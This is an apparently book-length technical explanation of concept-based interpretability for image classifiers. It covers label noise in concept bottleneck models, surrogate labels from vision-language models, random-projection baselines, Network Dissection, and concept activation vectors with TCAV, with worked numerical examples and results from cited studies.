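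These results depend on an imperfect standard, CUB labels averaged over each species, so a worker who accurately described an unusual bird could count as miscalibrated. Even so, the study undermines the usual assumption that a person who corrects a model is always right. Replacing a model's concept scores with the workers' probabilities fixed some wrong answers but also introduced new errors.

### What wrong labels do to a model

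Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, measured the damage from label errors by adding errors on purpose. Using the setup of Koh and colleagues, they flipped each yes-or-no concept label in the training data with a fixed probability. They did the same with Animals with Attributes 2 (AwA2), a dataset that covers 50 kinds of animal and 85 attributes.

| Labels flipped | Concept accuracy, CUB | Task accuracy, CUB | Task accuracy, AwA2 |
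|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.5% | 74.3% | 86.5% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 50.4% | 82.3% |
| 40% | 85.4% | 4.0% | 41.9% |

Flipping even 10% of the labels lowered task accuracy on CUB by 16.6 percentage points. Errors in the species labels did much less harm than errors in the concept labels. Accuracy on AwA2 fell less at first, perhaps because its animals differ in more ways than CUB's 200 bird species do.

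Concept accuracy falls by only 11 points, from 96.5% to 85.4%, while task accuracy falls almost to zero. With 112 concepts per photograph, that drop raises the number of wrong concepts from about four to about 16. Similar species may differ in only a few concepts, so 16 errors can easily hide the difference.

The errors are also concentrated in about 23% of the concepts, which lost more accuracy than average and which Park and colleagues call susceptible. With 40% of labels flipped, accuracy was 39.6% on the susceptible concepts, compared with 98.6% on the others. For 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts that mattered most to the answer were all susceptible.

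Park and colleagues suggest that these concepts are more ambiguous, but rarity may be a better explanation, since the flips were random. If a concept is present in 5% of photographs and 20% of its labels are flipped, then of every 100 photographs, four are still correctly marked "present" and 19 are wrongly marked "present". More than four in five of the "present" labels are then false. A network that learns little from such labels does best by answering "absent" most of the time, which would also explain why accuracy on the susceptible concepts fell below the 50% expected by chance.

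A training method that favours solutions less sensitive to small changes in the weights raised task accuracy from 50.4% to 54.2% at 20% noise. At 40% noise, even replacing every concept score with its correct value at test time raised the original model's accuracy to only 53.1%, because the part that predicts the species had also learned from inaccurate concepts.

*Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested a more realistic pattern of errors than flipping every label with equal probability. The chance of a flip depended on how sure the CUB worker had been, from 10% for the most certain labels to 40% for the least certain. These errors lowered the task accuracy of an ordinary concept bottleneck model only from 75.3% to 73.3%, but a more flexible variant lost almost ten points. The paper also proposed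 a training objective that assumes the recorded label is better than the model's own guess, but not that it is correct. With this objective, the same errors lowered the ordinary model's accuracy from 80.0% to 79.3%.

The small loss in the ordinary model is hard to reconcile with the 16.6-point loss that Park and colleagues found at a uniform 10%. Differences in training may partly explain this. Penaloza and colleagues trained the model on concepts and species together, so its concept scores can carry information about the species even where the concept labels are wrong. Task accuracy would then understate the damage. The concept scores did get worse in their experiment. The chance that a photograph with a concept scored higher for it than one without it fell from about 94% to 88%.

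Training can make a correct label wrong. Networks usually train on randomly cropped pictures, and a picture labeled "forked tail" keeps that label even if the crop cuts off the tail.

### Concepts that are missing from the list

A set of concepts can have perfect labels and still be incomplete, which means that it does not suffice to determine the right answer. For yes-or-no concepts, completeness has a simple measure. Group together all examples that have the same concept values c, and guess the most common answer y in each group. No method that sees only those values can do better on average, so the highest possible accuracy is

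A = Σ_c max_y p(c, y)

where p(c, y) is the share of examples with concept values c and answer y. If every group contains just one answer, A is 1 and the set is complete.

Penaloza and colleagues include a case in which the set of concepts is deliberately incomplete. A model has to sort photographs of celebrities into 256 classes using six yes-or-no concepts. These have only 2⁶ = 64 combinations, so on average four classes share each one. If all classes were equally common, accuracy could be at most 64/256, or 25%. Their ordinary concept bottleneck model reached 28.3%, presumably because the classes are not equally common or because its concept scores carry more information than a yes or a no.

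Some concepts go missing because they are too rare to learn. Koh and colleagues dropped eight of the 18 knee findings, including cysts and calcium deposits in the cartilage, because each was absent from at least 95% of the x-rays. Keeping them made the predicted grades less accurate. In SkinCon, only 22 of the 48 terms have at least 50 images in the larger of its two parts, and "burrow", the track that a scabies mite leaves in the skin, appears in only five images across both parts.

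Experts may also leave things out. The two dermatologists behind SkinCon looked for terms that describe the most common lesions, and Daneshjou and colleagues say that the list does not include every possible description. Some distinctions on the list are hard to make from a photograph. A flat spot is a "macule" if smaller than one centimetre across and a "patch" if larger, but a photograph often has no scale.

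Some of the evidence a doctor would use isn't in the image. A model built on SkinCon treated a scar as a sign that a lesion was harmless. But Daneshjou and colleagues point out that skin cancer can return next to the scar from an earlier operation, so a doctor would want to know how the patient got the scar.

The hardest concepts to list are those that experts use but cannot name. An experienced birder often recognises a species from its proportions and posture before checking any single mark, and may find it difficult to say how they identified it. Questionnaires about wing colour and bill shape will not capture this kind of recognition. Sinha and Zhang describe models that make up for a short list of concepts by learning extra ones without labels, but these have no names.

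## Can another dataset or another model supply the labels instead?

Unlike CUB, the knee x-rays and SkinCon, most image collections come with class names but no concept labels. Someone who wants to explain a classifier for mushrooms or car parts could pay people to label its pictures, but there are two cheaper options. One is to use an auxiliary dataset, a collection that other people have already labelled for another purpose. The other is to use a vision-language model, a network trained on pictures and text together, to produce surrogate labels for the task's own pictures.

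### The post-hoc concept bottleneck

Both kinds of label usually go into a post-hoc concept bottleneck, which starts from a trained network and leaves its weights alone. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe the common design. The frozen network turns a picture x into d activations, written a(x). A matrix W with one row per concept, called the concept projection, turns the activations into K concept scores. A simple classifier f, usually a single linear layer, turns the scores into an answer:

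ĉ = W·a(x), ŷ = f(ĉ)

Training takes two short steps. Developers first learn W from concept labels, then keep W fixed and fit f to the task's class labels.

The network never uses the concept scores from an ordinary probe. Here the scores do determine the answer, but f has replaced the last part of the original network. The two models may predict the same species in different ways, so the bottleneck explains the new model and not the original.

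### Borrowing examples from another dataset

Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025), in *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence: Metrics and Benchmarks*, explain how an auxiliary dataset supplies the rows of W. Each row is a concept activation vector, which a probe learns from roughly 100 pictures with the concept and 100 without. None of these pictures has to come from the task's dataset. The probe is a support vector machine, which is trained to find the boundary with the widest margin between the two groups.

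Broden is a common source of labels, but Tětková, Scheidt and colleagues (2024) point out in *Knowledge Graphs for Empirical Concept Retrieval* that collections like it cover only a limited range of concepts. They built a tool that collects examples on request from Wikimedia Commons, using databases that record how things are related. A user who enters "house" selects the building rather than the television series or the music genre, looks at some examples, and can switch to a broader concept such as "building" or a narrower one such as "cottage". The resulting concept vectors were accurate and robust. The tool probably works better for concepts that people use to categorize pictures than for concepts like "curved beak".

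Aysel and colleagues tested post-hoc bottlenecks on CUB and ranked the concepts for each picture by how much they contributed to the answer (each concept's score times its weight in f). In many cases, even the top concepts were not in the picture. They attribute this partly to concepts naturally occurring together, which makes it hard for a probe to separate them.

### Asking a vision-language model

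CLIP, the most widely used vision-language model for this purpose, has one encoder for pictures and one for text, trained to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. The cosine similarity between a photograph's vector and the vector for "red wing" can therefore serve as the photograph's score for that concept. It is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

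Label-free CBM builds a bottleneck from such scores. Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, give its prompts and filters, and Schmalwasser and colleagues describe how it labels pictures:

1. For each class, a language model lists the most important features for recognising it, the things people commonly see around it, and the broader categories it belongs to.
2. A program discards phrases longer than 30 characters, phrases too similar to a class name (cosine above 0.85) and near-duplicates (above 0.9).
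3. CLIP scores every training picture for every remaining phrase. These scores are the surrogate labels.
4. Training adjusts W until each concept's scores rise and fall across the pictures as CLIP's do. The measure of fit standardises and cubes both sets of numbers first, so strong matches count most.
5. With W fixed, developers fit a linear classifier in which most weights are zero.

The name refers only to concept labels, since the last step still requires the class of every picture. The prompts are also designed to elicit context. Their worked example for the tench, a freshwater fish, includes "a pond", so the list of concepts can contain things that are not part of the fish.

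VLG-CBM (short for vision-language-guided) uses an object detector instead and gets yes-or-no labels:

1. A language model proposes phrases for each class.
2. Grounding DINO, a detector that can search for whatever a phrase describes, draws boxes on the picture and gives each box a phrase and a confidence.
3. A concept counts as present if at least one of its boxes exceeds a set confidence, and as absent otherwise.
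4. A concept predictor trains on these labels as if people had supplied them. Developers can add cut-outs of the boxes to the training pictures to make it rely less on the background.
5. A sparse linear classifier predicts the class from the concept scores.

The boxes let a person check whether a "curved beak" label came from a beak. But *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) objects that these labels depend on the picture's class. Shi and colleagues, for example, query a detector only about the concepts listed for the picture's class and record a zero for all others. If "crest" is not on the list for a species, every bird of that species gets the label "no crest", even if the photograph shows one. Such labels partly encode the species, as CUB's majority-vote labels do.

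The main arguments for surrogate labels are that they are cheaper than expert labels and available for more tasks. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026) note in *Concepts Worth Having* that expert labels exist for only a few tasks, whereas surrogate labels make concept models possible for many more, with similar or better task accuracy. Adding a concept takes one more phrase instead of thousands of human judgments. Because the model labels the task's own pictures, there is no risk that the labeled examples look different from those in the task.

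### Why random concepts predict almost as well

High task accuracy is weak evidence that any of these methods has worked. Schmalwasser and colleagues filled W with random numbers, scaled each row to length 1, and trained only f. They did this on CUB, two sets of everyday photographs (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100) and a set of artificial pictures. As they added random directions, task accuracy approached that of the network without a bottleneck. Bottlenecks with named concepts, taken from Broden, GPT-3 or a database of common-sense knowledge, were only marginally more accurate than random ones of the same size.

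A small example shows why. Suppose a network has just two activations, a₁ and a₂, and its score for "cardinal" is 3a₁ − a₂. Replace the activations with two arbitrary mixtures of them:

c₁ = 0.6a₁ + 0.8a₂, c₂ = 0.8a₁ − 0.6a₂

Solving these equations gives a₁ = 0.6c₁ + 0.8c₂ and a₂ = 0.8c₁ − 0.6c₂, so the old score equals c₁ + 3c₂. A classifier that weights c₁ by 1 and c₂ by 3 therefore reproduces the old network exactly. If someone had named the mixtures "crest" and "red wing", the model would seem to recognise cardinals mainly by their red wings.

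Real networks have hundreds or thousands of activations, but these tend to lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions, m. If the surface is flat, the activations are a = Uz, where z is a list of m numbers and U is a fixed matrix. A random matrix R with at least m rows gives the scores ĉ = RUz. With probability 1 no information about z is lost, and

a = U(RU)⁺ĉ

where ⁺ marks the pseudoinverse, a matrix that undoes the multiplication by RU. The classifier f can do this and apply the old network's final weights in a single linear layer. If the surface is curved, the number of random directions needed to preserve its geometry grows in proportion to m but only with the logarithm of d, and f may have to be more complex than one layer. In the experiments, Schmalwasser and colleagues could indeed rebuild the activations more accurately as they added random directions.

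Even with real concept labels, f can still do the same thing, which is one form of leakage. Some developers therefore limit how many concepts each answer may use. Shi and colleagues, for example, compare models that use about five concepts per answer.

### A test with known concepts

Testing the concept projection directly makes more sense. Schmalwasser and colleagues call a projection faithful if its scores differ as little as possible, on average, from the true concepts on the task's own data. This definition is closer to concept accuracy than to faithfulness in the usual sense.

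They measured it on Elements, a collection of artificial pictures in which the shape, colour and texture of every object are known. The task is to assign a single object, such as a red striped square, to one of 36 classes. For each source of concept labels, they trained a classifier on the concept scores as usual. They also gave the same scores to a classifier that uses the true rule connecting concepts to classes.

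| Source of the concept labels | Concept accuracy on the task | Trained classifier | True-rule classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, task pictures | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels, out-of-distribution pictures | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| Task pictures, 25% random label noise | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The trained classifier scores 99% or 100% in every row, so its accuracy could not have revealed any of the failures. The out-of-distribution examples were visually different pictures, such as abstract patterns, that shared only the concept. The projection was 98% accurate on held-out pictures of that kind, so testing it on the auxiliary data would not have revealed the problem either.

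Concept accuracy can mislead too. With Grounding DINO's labels it was 85%, but the true-rule classifier was barely better than guessing (1 in 36, or 2.8%). The detector was poor at finding the concepts, and since most concepts are absent from any one picture, a model can be right most of the time by answering "absent". Conversely, with examples from a dataset similar to the task, concept accuracy was only 70% but the true-rule classifier reached 99%. The learned directions were nearly identical to the correct ones, so presumably only the cut-off between "present" and "absent" was wrong.

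The researchers acknowledge that Elements is a hard test for models trained on natural photographs, because it shows geometric shapes on a white background. So the low scores for CLIP and Grounding DINO may not carry over to images of birds.

### When the example pictures look different

Covariate shift means that the pictures change while the meaning of the concept stays the same. "Striped" means the same for a sheet of wallpaper as for a small striped square, but the two can produce quite different activations. Schmalwasser and colleagues use a result from learning theory to limit the damage:

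task error ≤ auxiliary error + D/2 + Ω + λ

Both errors are those of the concept scores. D measures how different the two sets of pictures are, Ω allows for the limited number of examples, and λ is the combined error, on both sets, of the best single projection. To estimate D, they train a classifier to tell from a picture's activations which set it comes from. If this classifier is wrong a share ε of the time, then

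D ≈ 2(1 − 2ε)

If the classifier can only guess, ε is 0.5 and D is 0. If it is wrong 10% of the time, D is 1.6, and the task error could be 80 percentage points above the auxiliary error. If it is never wrong, D is 2 and the bound allows any task error. The formula is therefore a weak guarantee, but D can still help choose between auxiliary datasets, and estimating it requires no concept labels for the task.

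On Elements, the correlation between D and the rise in concept error when the pictures changed was above 0.9. For CUB and Broden it was above 0.85, but two datasets allow only four pairings, and two of those match a dataset with itself. In the CUB and Broden experiment, the pictures with a concept came from one dataset and the pictures without it from the other, so a probe for "beak" could classify its training examples correctly just by telling the two datasets apart. This may account for part of the poor transfer.

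The researchers also assume that λ is negligible. This requires both datasets to use each word the same way, because otherwise no single projection can fit both.

### When label errors do harm

Surrogate labels avoid covariate shift but contain errors, and whether these matter depends on their pattern. Write c̃ for the surrogate label of one concept, c* for the true label and δ = c̃ − c* for the error. When W is a linear layer and the training method is a standard one, training stops where the average of (ĉ − c̃)·aⱼ is zero for every activation aⱼ. Training on the true labels would stop where the average of (ĉ − c*)·aⱼ is zero, and this can be split into two parts:

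E[(ĉ − c*)·aⱼ] = E[(ĉ − c̃)·aⱼ] + E[δ·aⱼ]

E is the average over the task's pictures. The first term on the right is already zero, so the surrogate labels give the same projection as the true ones if E[δ·aⱼ] = 0 for every activation aⱼ, meaning that the label errors are unrelated to what the network detects.

Suppose 50 of 100 photographs show water, and 20 of those 50 also show a boat. One activation is 1 when there is water and 0 otherwise. If a model marks "boat" whenever it detects water, it makes 30 errors, all in pictures where the activation is 1, and the average of δ·a is 0.3. Training on these labels then produces a water detector named "boat". If the model instead misses ten boats and marks "boat" in ten water pictures that have none, the 20 errors cancel and the average is 0, at least for this activation.

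Randomly flipped labels do not quite meet this condition, because the errors depend on the concept. A flip can only turn "present" into "absent" where the concept is present, and the reverse where it is absent. But this dependence does little damage. With a quarter of the labels flipped, pictures with the concept have a 75% chance of the label "present" and the others have a 25% chance. A projection trained on enough pictures will produce scores near 0.75 and 0.25 instead of 1 and 0, and a cut-off at 0.5 still separates them. This fits the 98% in the table.

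Random flips did much more damage in Park and colleagues' experiments on CUB. CUB has few photographs per species and many rare concepts, so errors have less chance to average out. Their method also trained a whole network, which can memorise individual wrong labels more easily than a single linear layer.

On both Elements and CUB, the errors of CLIP, DINOv3 and Grounding DINO correlated significantly with the network's activations, while random flips showed hardly more correlation than chance. The strength of the correlation is less useful for choosing between models. On Elements it averaged 0.152 for CLIP, 0.155 for DINOv3 and 0.142 for Grounding DINO. Schmalwasser and colleagues prefer Grounding DINO for its lower correlation, even though its labels led to the 4% result. The number of errors also matters, and measuring either the number or the correlation requires true labels for at least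 a sample of the pictures.

### How well models label real pictures

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) compared the labels of three models with existing reference labels. Each cell gives precision (the share of a model's labels that are correct), then recall (the share of the true cases that the model finds).

| Annotator | Shapes3D (artificial scenes) | CelebA (celebrity faces) | CUB |
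|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 32%, 30% | 58%, 65% | 53%, 58% |
| Grounding DINO | 18%, 64% | 56%, 54% | 97%, 90% |
| LLaVA-Phi3 | 13%, 13% | 69%, 67% | 92%, 66% |

The concepts in Shapes3D are plain colours and shapes, which surely appeared in these models' training data. The researchers suspect that the artificial images are too unlike that data for the models to label them well. A model that labels one dataset well may therefore label another poorly.

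Grounding DINO's 97% precision on CUB is surprisingly high, given how often the crowd workers' labels differ from CUB's class-level labels. If the comparison used those class-level labels and the detector searched only for concepts on each species' list, as in VLG-CBM, then much of that precision came from the list.

These are small models by the standards of 2026, and direct tests of larger ones on visual concepts are scarce. De Santis and colleagues used GPT-4.1, which agreed with CUB's labels 74.00% of the time when it saw one picture at a time and 69.46% when it saw 25 pictures in a grid. How good these figures are depends on the sample. About 80% of CUB's concept labels are "absent", so a model that always answered "absent" would beat both figures on the full collection but get only 50% on a balanced sample. Cost is also still a problem. The researchers used grids because they are much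 cheaper, and could afford to label only about 1,000 pictures per concept.

Newer models have done well at related work. For *OmniTaskonomy* (2026), Gemini 3.7 Flash, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 sorted test questions by the ability they require, and human reviewers accepted 94.5% of the labels they checked. But the reviewers saw only cases where at least two models had agreed, and the labels describe tasks rather than things visible in a picture. For *MAVEN* (2026), three models chose labels of social values by majority vote, and people who checked the labels changed 15.6% of them, ranging from 3.9% for "democracy" to 25.1% for "peace".

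A majority vote removes errors that the models make independently, but not errors that they share. If all three wrongly answer "boat" because a picture shows water, the vote will be unanimous. Developers are giving such models more of the labeling work. *VIGOR* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to check every picture for concepts in a 3,011-concept vocabulary that the existing labels had missed.

Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026), in *Caption Bottleneck Models*, avoid having to choose a list of concepts in advance. A vision-language model writes several captions for each picture, a program removes the class names, and a second model predicts the class from the text alone. But a caption can be wrong, just as a label can, for example by mentioning a red wing that the picture doesn't show.

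### Adding a few hundred expert labels

In *Concepts Worth Having*, Debole and colleagues combine a vision model with a small amount of expert labelling. An expert labels some of the pictures, and the vision model turns every picture into a vector. For each concept, a statistical method called a Gaussian process extends the expert's labels to pictures with similar vectors. It also estimates how uncertain each result is, so the expert can label the most uncertain concepts next.

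They measured the quality of the concepts with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. The middle column uses CLIP's picture vectors and 340 labelled examples.

| Dataset | Best of three models with surrogate labels only | 340 expert-labelled examples | Ordinary bottleneck, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | 0.57 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| CelebA | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
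| Skin lesions | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| CUB | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.86 |

On Shapes3D, 340 examples are less than 1% of the training pictures. CLIP's vectors evidently contain a great deal of information about shape and colour, although CLIP's own labels for the same concepts were poor. As with u and v in the example of size and hue, the difficulty is finding the right direction. The phrase alone does not identify it, but a few hundred labelled examples come much closer.

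## How is a concept found in a network that is already trained?

Post-hoc analysis starts with a trained network and a set of labelled examples. With Network Dissection, researchers look for single units that respond to a concept. With concept activation vectors, they look for a direction in a layer's activations, which can involve every unit in the layer, and then measure how the network's output changes along that direction.

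### Network Dissection

Network Dissection applies to convolutional networks, the usual kind for images until a few years ago. A convolutional unit applies the same weights at every position in the picture, so its output is a coarse grid of numbers, called an activation map. If a unit responds to heads, its map has high values where the heads are. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, turned this into a measurement with four steps:

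1. Run every picture in Broden through the network and record the unit's activation maps.
2. Find the threshold that only 0.5% of the unit's activations exceed, counting all positions in all pictures.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the labelled picture and mark the pixels above the threshold. Call this area M.
4. Compare M with L, the area that people have labelled with the concept.

The comparison uses intersection over union (IoU), with both sums running over the pictures:

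IoU = Σ|M ∩ L| / Σ|M ∪ L|

Suppose in one picture the unit's area covers 40 pixels, the labelled head covers 60, and the two share 20. Together they cover 40 + 60 − 20 = 80 pixels, so the IoU is 20/80 = 0.25, compared with 1 for a perfect match.

Bau and colleagues computed the IoU of every unit with each of Broden's 1,197 concepts. They named each unit after the concept it matched best and counted it as a detector if that IoU was above 0.04. This threshold is low, but even good matches score far below 1. In their examples, the best train unit in the network ResNet-152 scores 0.293, and the best house unit in VGG-16 scores 0.070.

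The threshold partly explains these low scores. A unit marks roughly 0.5% of the total area, so its IoU with a concept that covers 5% can't exceed 0.1, even when every marked pixel lies on the concept. The 0.04 cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, but Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs change the number of detectors but not which networks have more of them.

Human raters also checked the names. They saw 15 pictures with a unit's most active patches highlighted, and decided whether a phrase described most of the patches. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image network, they accepted 71% of the automatic names and 91% of the names written by other people. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. Both layers' results cover only units that people could interpret, which in the last layer were 194 of 256.

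Some mismatches occur because a unit can only get a name that is on Broden's list. A unit that responds to something else will get a poor name or none. For example, one unit was named "crosswalk" where people had written "horizontal lines".

### Which concepts have their own units

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) examined a VGG-16 network trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They raised the share of marked positions to 1% and used a segmentation model (a network that outlines objects) to label areas for 1,825 concepts. The 512 units in the last convolutional layer matched 93 concepts: 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Some concepts were matched by several units.

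This network was trained on scene labels, such as "runway" and "hangar", and had no object labels such as "airplane". Its unit 150 still matched airplanes with an IoU of 0.09. Used alone, the unit separated airplanes from other objects in ImageNet, a different collection of photographs, with 85.6% accuracy, where chance is 50%. A unit with a low IoU can therefore still be a good detector.

The kinds of concept found in a network depend on the layer and on the task the network was trained for. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) counted the interpretable units in an AlexNet trained on scenes. The first layer had 36 colour units and 2 object units, while the last had 12 colour units and 114 object units. Networks trained to recognise scenes had more detectors than networks trained to recognise single objects, perhaps because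 a scene contains many objects. A network trained to add colour to grey pictures had almost no colour detectors, presumably because its input had no colour.

The 2020 experiments also switched units off by setting their output to zero, because overlap with a concept doesn't show that a unit affects the answer. For each scene, Bau and colleagues ranked the units by how much accuracy fell without them. The four most important units for "ski resort" were detectors for snow, mountains, houses and trees. Without them, accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%. Without the top 20 units, it fell to 53.5%, close to the 50% expected by chance, while accuracy over all 365 scenes barely changed.

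### Rotating the axes

Each unit in a layer is one axis of the space of activations. In the example of size and hue, turning the axes by 45 degrees gave u and v, which hold the same information, but neither of which matches "size" or "hue". It was therefore unclear whether single units are easier to interpret than combinations of units, and some earlier research had found that random combinations were just as easy to interpret.

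In *Network Dissection*, Bau and colleagues tested this on the 256 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer. They multiplied the activations a by a random rotation matrix Q, so that each new unit was a weighted mixture of all the old ones:

r = Qa, a = Qᵀr

The second equation recovers the old activations exactly, so a network that first undoes the rotation gives the same outputs as before. But the rotation reduced the number of different concepts with a detector by 80%, and smaller rotations reduced it less.

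Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two networks, and both lost many detectors. They also retrained a network's upper layers on rotated activations, and the network reached 51.7% accuracy, compared with 51.9% after retraining without the rotation.

Training had therefore aligned some concepts with single units, although the task did not require it. A plausible cause is that the function that turns negative numbers into zero acts on each unit separately, which makes the original axes different from other directions. The experiments don't settle whether this is the cause. Bau and colleagues found fewer detectors in a network trained with batch normalization, which rescales each unit's activations, and they suggest that this rescaling lets the axes rotate more easily during training.

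After the rotation, the layer still contains every concept it did before. If one unit detected airplanes, a particular combination of the new units now detects them, but Network Dissection will not detect this because it tests only one unit at a time.

Later versions relax other restrictions. Lee and colleagues describe one that labels a unit with a logical combination of concepts, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue", and another, MILAN, that generates a short description in ordinary language. A third, CLIP-Dissect, needs no labelled areas. It uses CLIP to match the pictures that activate a unit most to one of 20,000 common English words, so its names depend on how well CLIP recognises each concept.

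### Concept activation vectors

Kim and colleagues define a concept by a set of example pictures and look for it in a whole layer at once. To find "striped":

1. Collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the chosen layer's activations. For a convolutional layer, string all the activation maps together into one long vector a.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets. It learns weights w and an offset b so that w·a + b is above 0 for striped pictures and below 0 for the others, as far as possible.
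4. Divide w by its length. The result is the concept activation vector v.

The boundary between the two groups consists of the points where w·a + b = 0. If two points lie on it, subtracting one equation from the other shows that w is perpendicular to the line between them. So w is the boundary's normal vector, and moving the activations along it increases the classifier's score for "striped" more than moving the same distance in any other direction.

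Rotating the axes doesn't change the dot product of the concept vector v and the activations a. A rotation Q turns them into Qv and Qa, and (Qv)·(Qa) = v·a. A concept spread over hundreds of units is therefore no harder to find in principle than one with its own unit.

Some researchers now skip the classifier and subtract the average activations of the random pictures from those of the concept pictures. *ConEx* (2026) uses this difference of means and describes it as more robust to small disturbances. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) cites a measurement in which this method was about 46 times faster on average.

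### From a direction to a score

A vector that separates the examples shows that the concept can be decoded from the layer. Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) measures how the network's score for a class changes with the concept.

Write h(a) for the zebra score that the remaining layers compute from the activations. Now move the activations of one zebra photograph x a tiny distance ε along v. The rate at which the score changes is the directional derivative, which Kim and colleagues call conceptual sensitivity:

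S(x) = lim_(ε→0) [h(a(x) + εv) − h(a(x))] / ε = ∇h(a(x)) · v

The gradient ∇h lists how fast the score changes with each activation, and software computes it routinely. The TCAV score is the share of the class for which the sensitivity is positive:

TCAV = (number of zebra photographs with S(x) > 0) / (number of zebra photographs)

Suppose a layer has two units, the vector for "striped" is v = (0.6, 0.8), and there are three zebra photographs. The vector has length 1, since 0.6² + 0.8² = 1.

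| Photograph | Gradient of the zebra score | Gradient · v | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, −1) | 1.2 − 0.8 | 0.4 |
| B | (0.5, −1) | 0.3 − 0.8 | −0.5 |
| C | (1, 1) | 0.6 + 0.8 | 1.4 |

Two of the three sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 2/3. Moving photograph A's activations by 0.01 along v would raise its zebra score by about 0.004. The same move would lower photograph B's score.

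A score of 2/3 means that slightly more "striped" would raise the zebra score for two thirds of the zebras, not that stripes account for two thirds of the decision. Photographs A and C count equally, although C is more than three times as sensitive.

The choice of layer also affects the TCAV score. If only one linear layer remains above the chosen one, the gradient is the same for every photograph, so the score can only be 0 or 1.

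Related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, often have similar vectors, so Kim and colleagues also use relative vectors. To test "striped" against other textures, an analyst replaces the random pictures with dotted and meshed ones, and the classifier must learn what distinguishes stripes from other patterns.

### Testing a score against chance

A classifier returns a vector for any two sets of pictures, even if both are random, and a meaningless vector can have an extreme score. In the example, the direction (1, 0) gives sensitivities of 2, 0.5 and 1, which are all positive, so the score is 1. The opposite direction, (−1, 0), scores 0. If a random direction is as likely as its opposite, the scores average 0.5 over many random directions, but a single score is not very informative.

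Kim and colleagues guard against this by training the vector many times, typically 500, with a new set of random pictures each time. They then apply a two-sided t-test. With n scores whose average is m and whose standard deviation is s,

t = (m − 0.5) / (s/√n)

If t is farther from 0 than chance would be likely to produce, they accept that the concept is related to the class. They also halve the significance level, a standard correction for testing two hypotheses. In one layer, "dotted" had a high score for zebras, but this test eliminated it. Later researchers often use fewer runs. *E-TCAV* (2026), for example, trains 30 vectors per concept and tests at the 5% level.

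A statistically significant effect can still be small. If 500 runs average 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.1, t is about 4.5, which is highly significant, but the concept raises the class score only slightly more often than it lowers it. The test also can't detect a badly chosen set of concept pictures, because the same set is used in every run. If all the striped pictures show fabric, every run will find much the same direction for "striped fabric".

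More random pictures make the vector more stable. Wenkmann and Garreau proved, under mild assumptions, that its variance falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random pictures. The TCAV score does not necessarily stabilize in the same way. When a photograph's true sensitivity is zero, tiny changes in the vector can flip the sign of its measured sensitivity, so the photograph keeps switching between counting fully and not counting at all. Averaging the score over several runs reduces this variation.

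Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, propose replacing the yes-or-no count for each picture with Φ(αS), where S is the sensitivity, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and α sets how sharply the value changes around zero. A sensitivity near zero then counts as about one half. With α = 1, the three zebras count as 0.66, 0.31 and 0.92, and the score is 0.63 instead of 0.67. They also recommend using all the available pictures to train one good vector instead of dividing them among many noisier ones, as is usual.

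### What the first experiments found

Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to two widely used image networks, GoogLeNet and Inception-v3. "Red" mattered for classifying fire engines, "striped" for zebras and "Siberian husky" for dogsleds. Other results revealed biases. For example, "female" scored high for aprons. Using only 30 example pictures per concept, they found that "arms" was the most important of the concepts they tried for dumbbells. This fits an earlier finding that pictures generated so that a network would classify them as dumbbells also showed an arm holding the dumbbell.

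These results are plausible, but nobody knows what such a network relies on. In their caption experiment with pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, Kim and colleagues had an approximate answer to check against. They could estimate how much each of the four networks had relied on the object from its accuracy on pictures without captions.

One concept vector was trained on photographs of the object and another on captions with all the other pixels shuffled. For cabs, all four networks relied more on the object than on the caption, and the TCAV scores reflected this. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose as the training captions became less reliable, and so did the TCAV score for the object. This is good evidence that TCAV can identify which of two very different candidates a network relies on, but distinguishing "curved beak" from other features of the same bird is much harder.

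The 52% result for saliency maps came from the same networks. The two kinds of map never both conveyed the right answer. But the participants never saw TCAV scores, so the experiment doesn't compare how well people understand TCAV and saliency maps. A number for each concept is probably easier to read than a map, though people could misread it too, for instance as the concept's share of the decision.

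The medical test used a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, from photographs of the retina. The grades run from 0 (no disease) to 4 (most severe). Doctors assign them by looking for signs such as tiny bulges in the blood vessels or scars from laser treatment. For grade 4, TCAV gave high scores to the signs doctors use and a low score to one they don't.

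For grade 1, one type of aneurysm had a fairly high score, although doctors associate it with grade 2. The network also often graded these mild cases as grade 2. The doctor Kim and colleagues consulted said she would like to tell the model to give this aneurysm less weight for grade 1.

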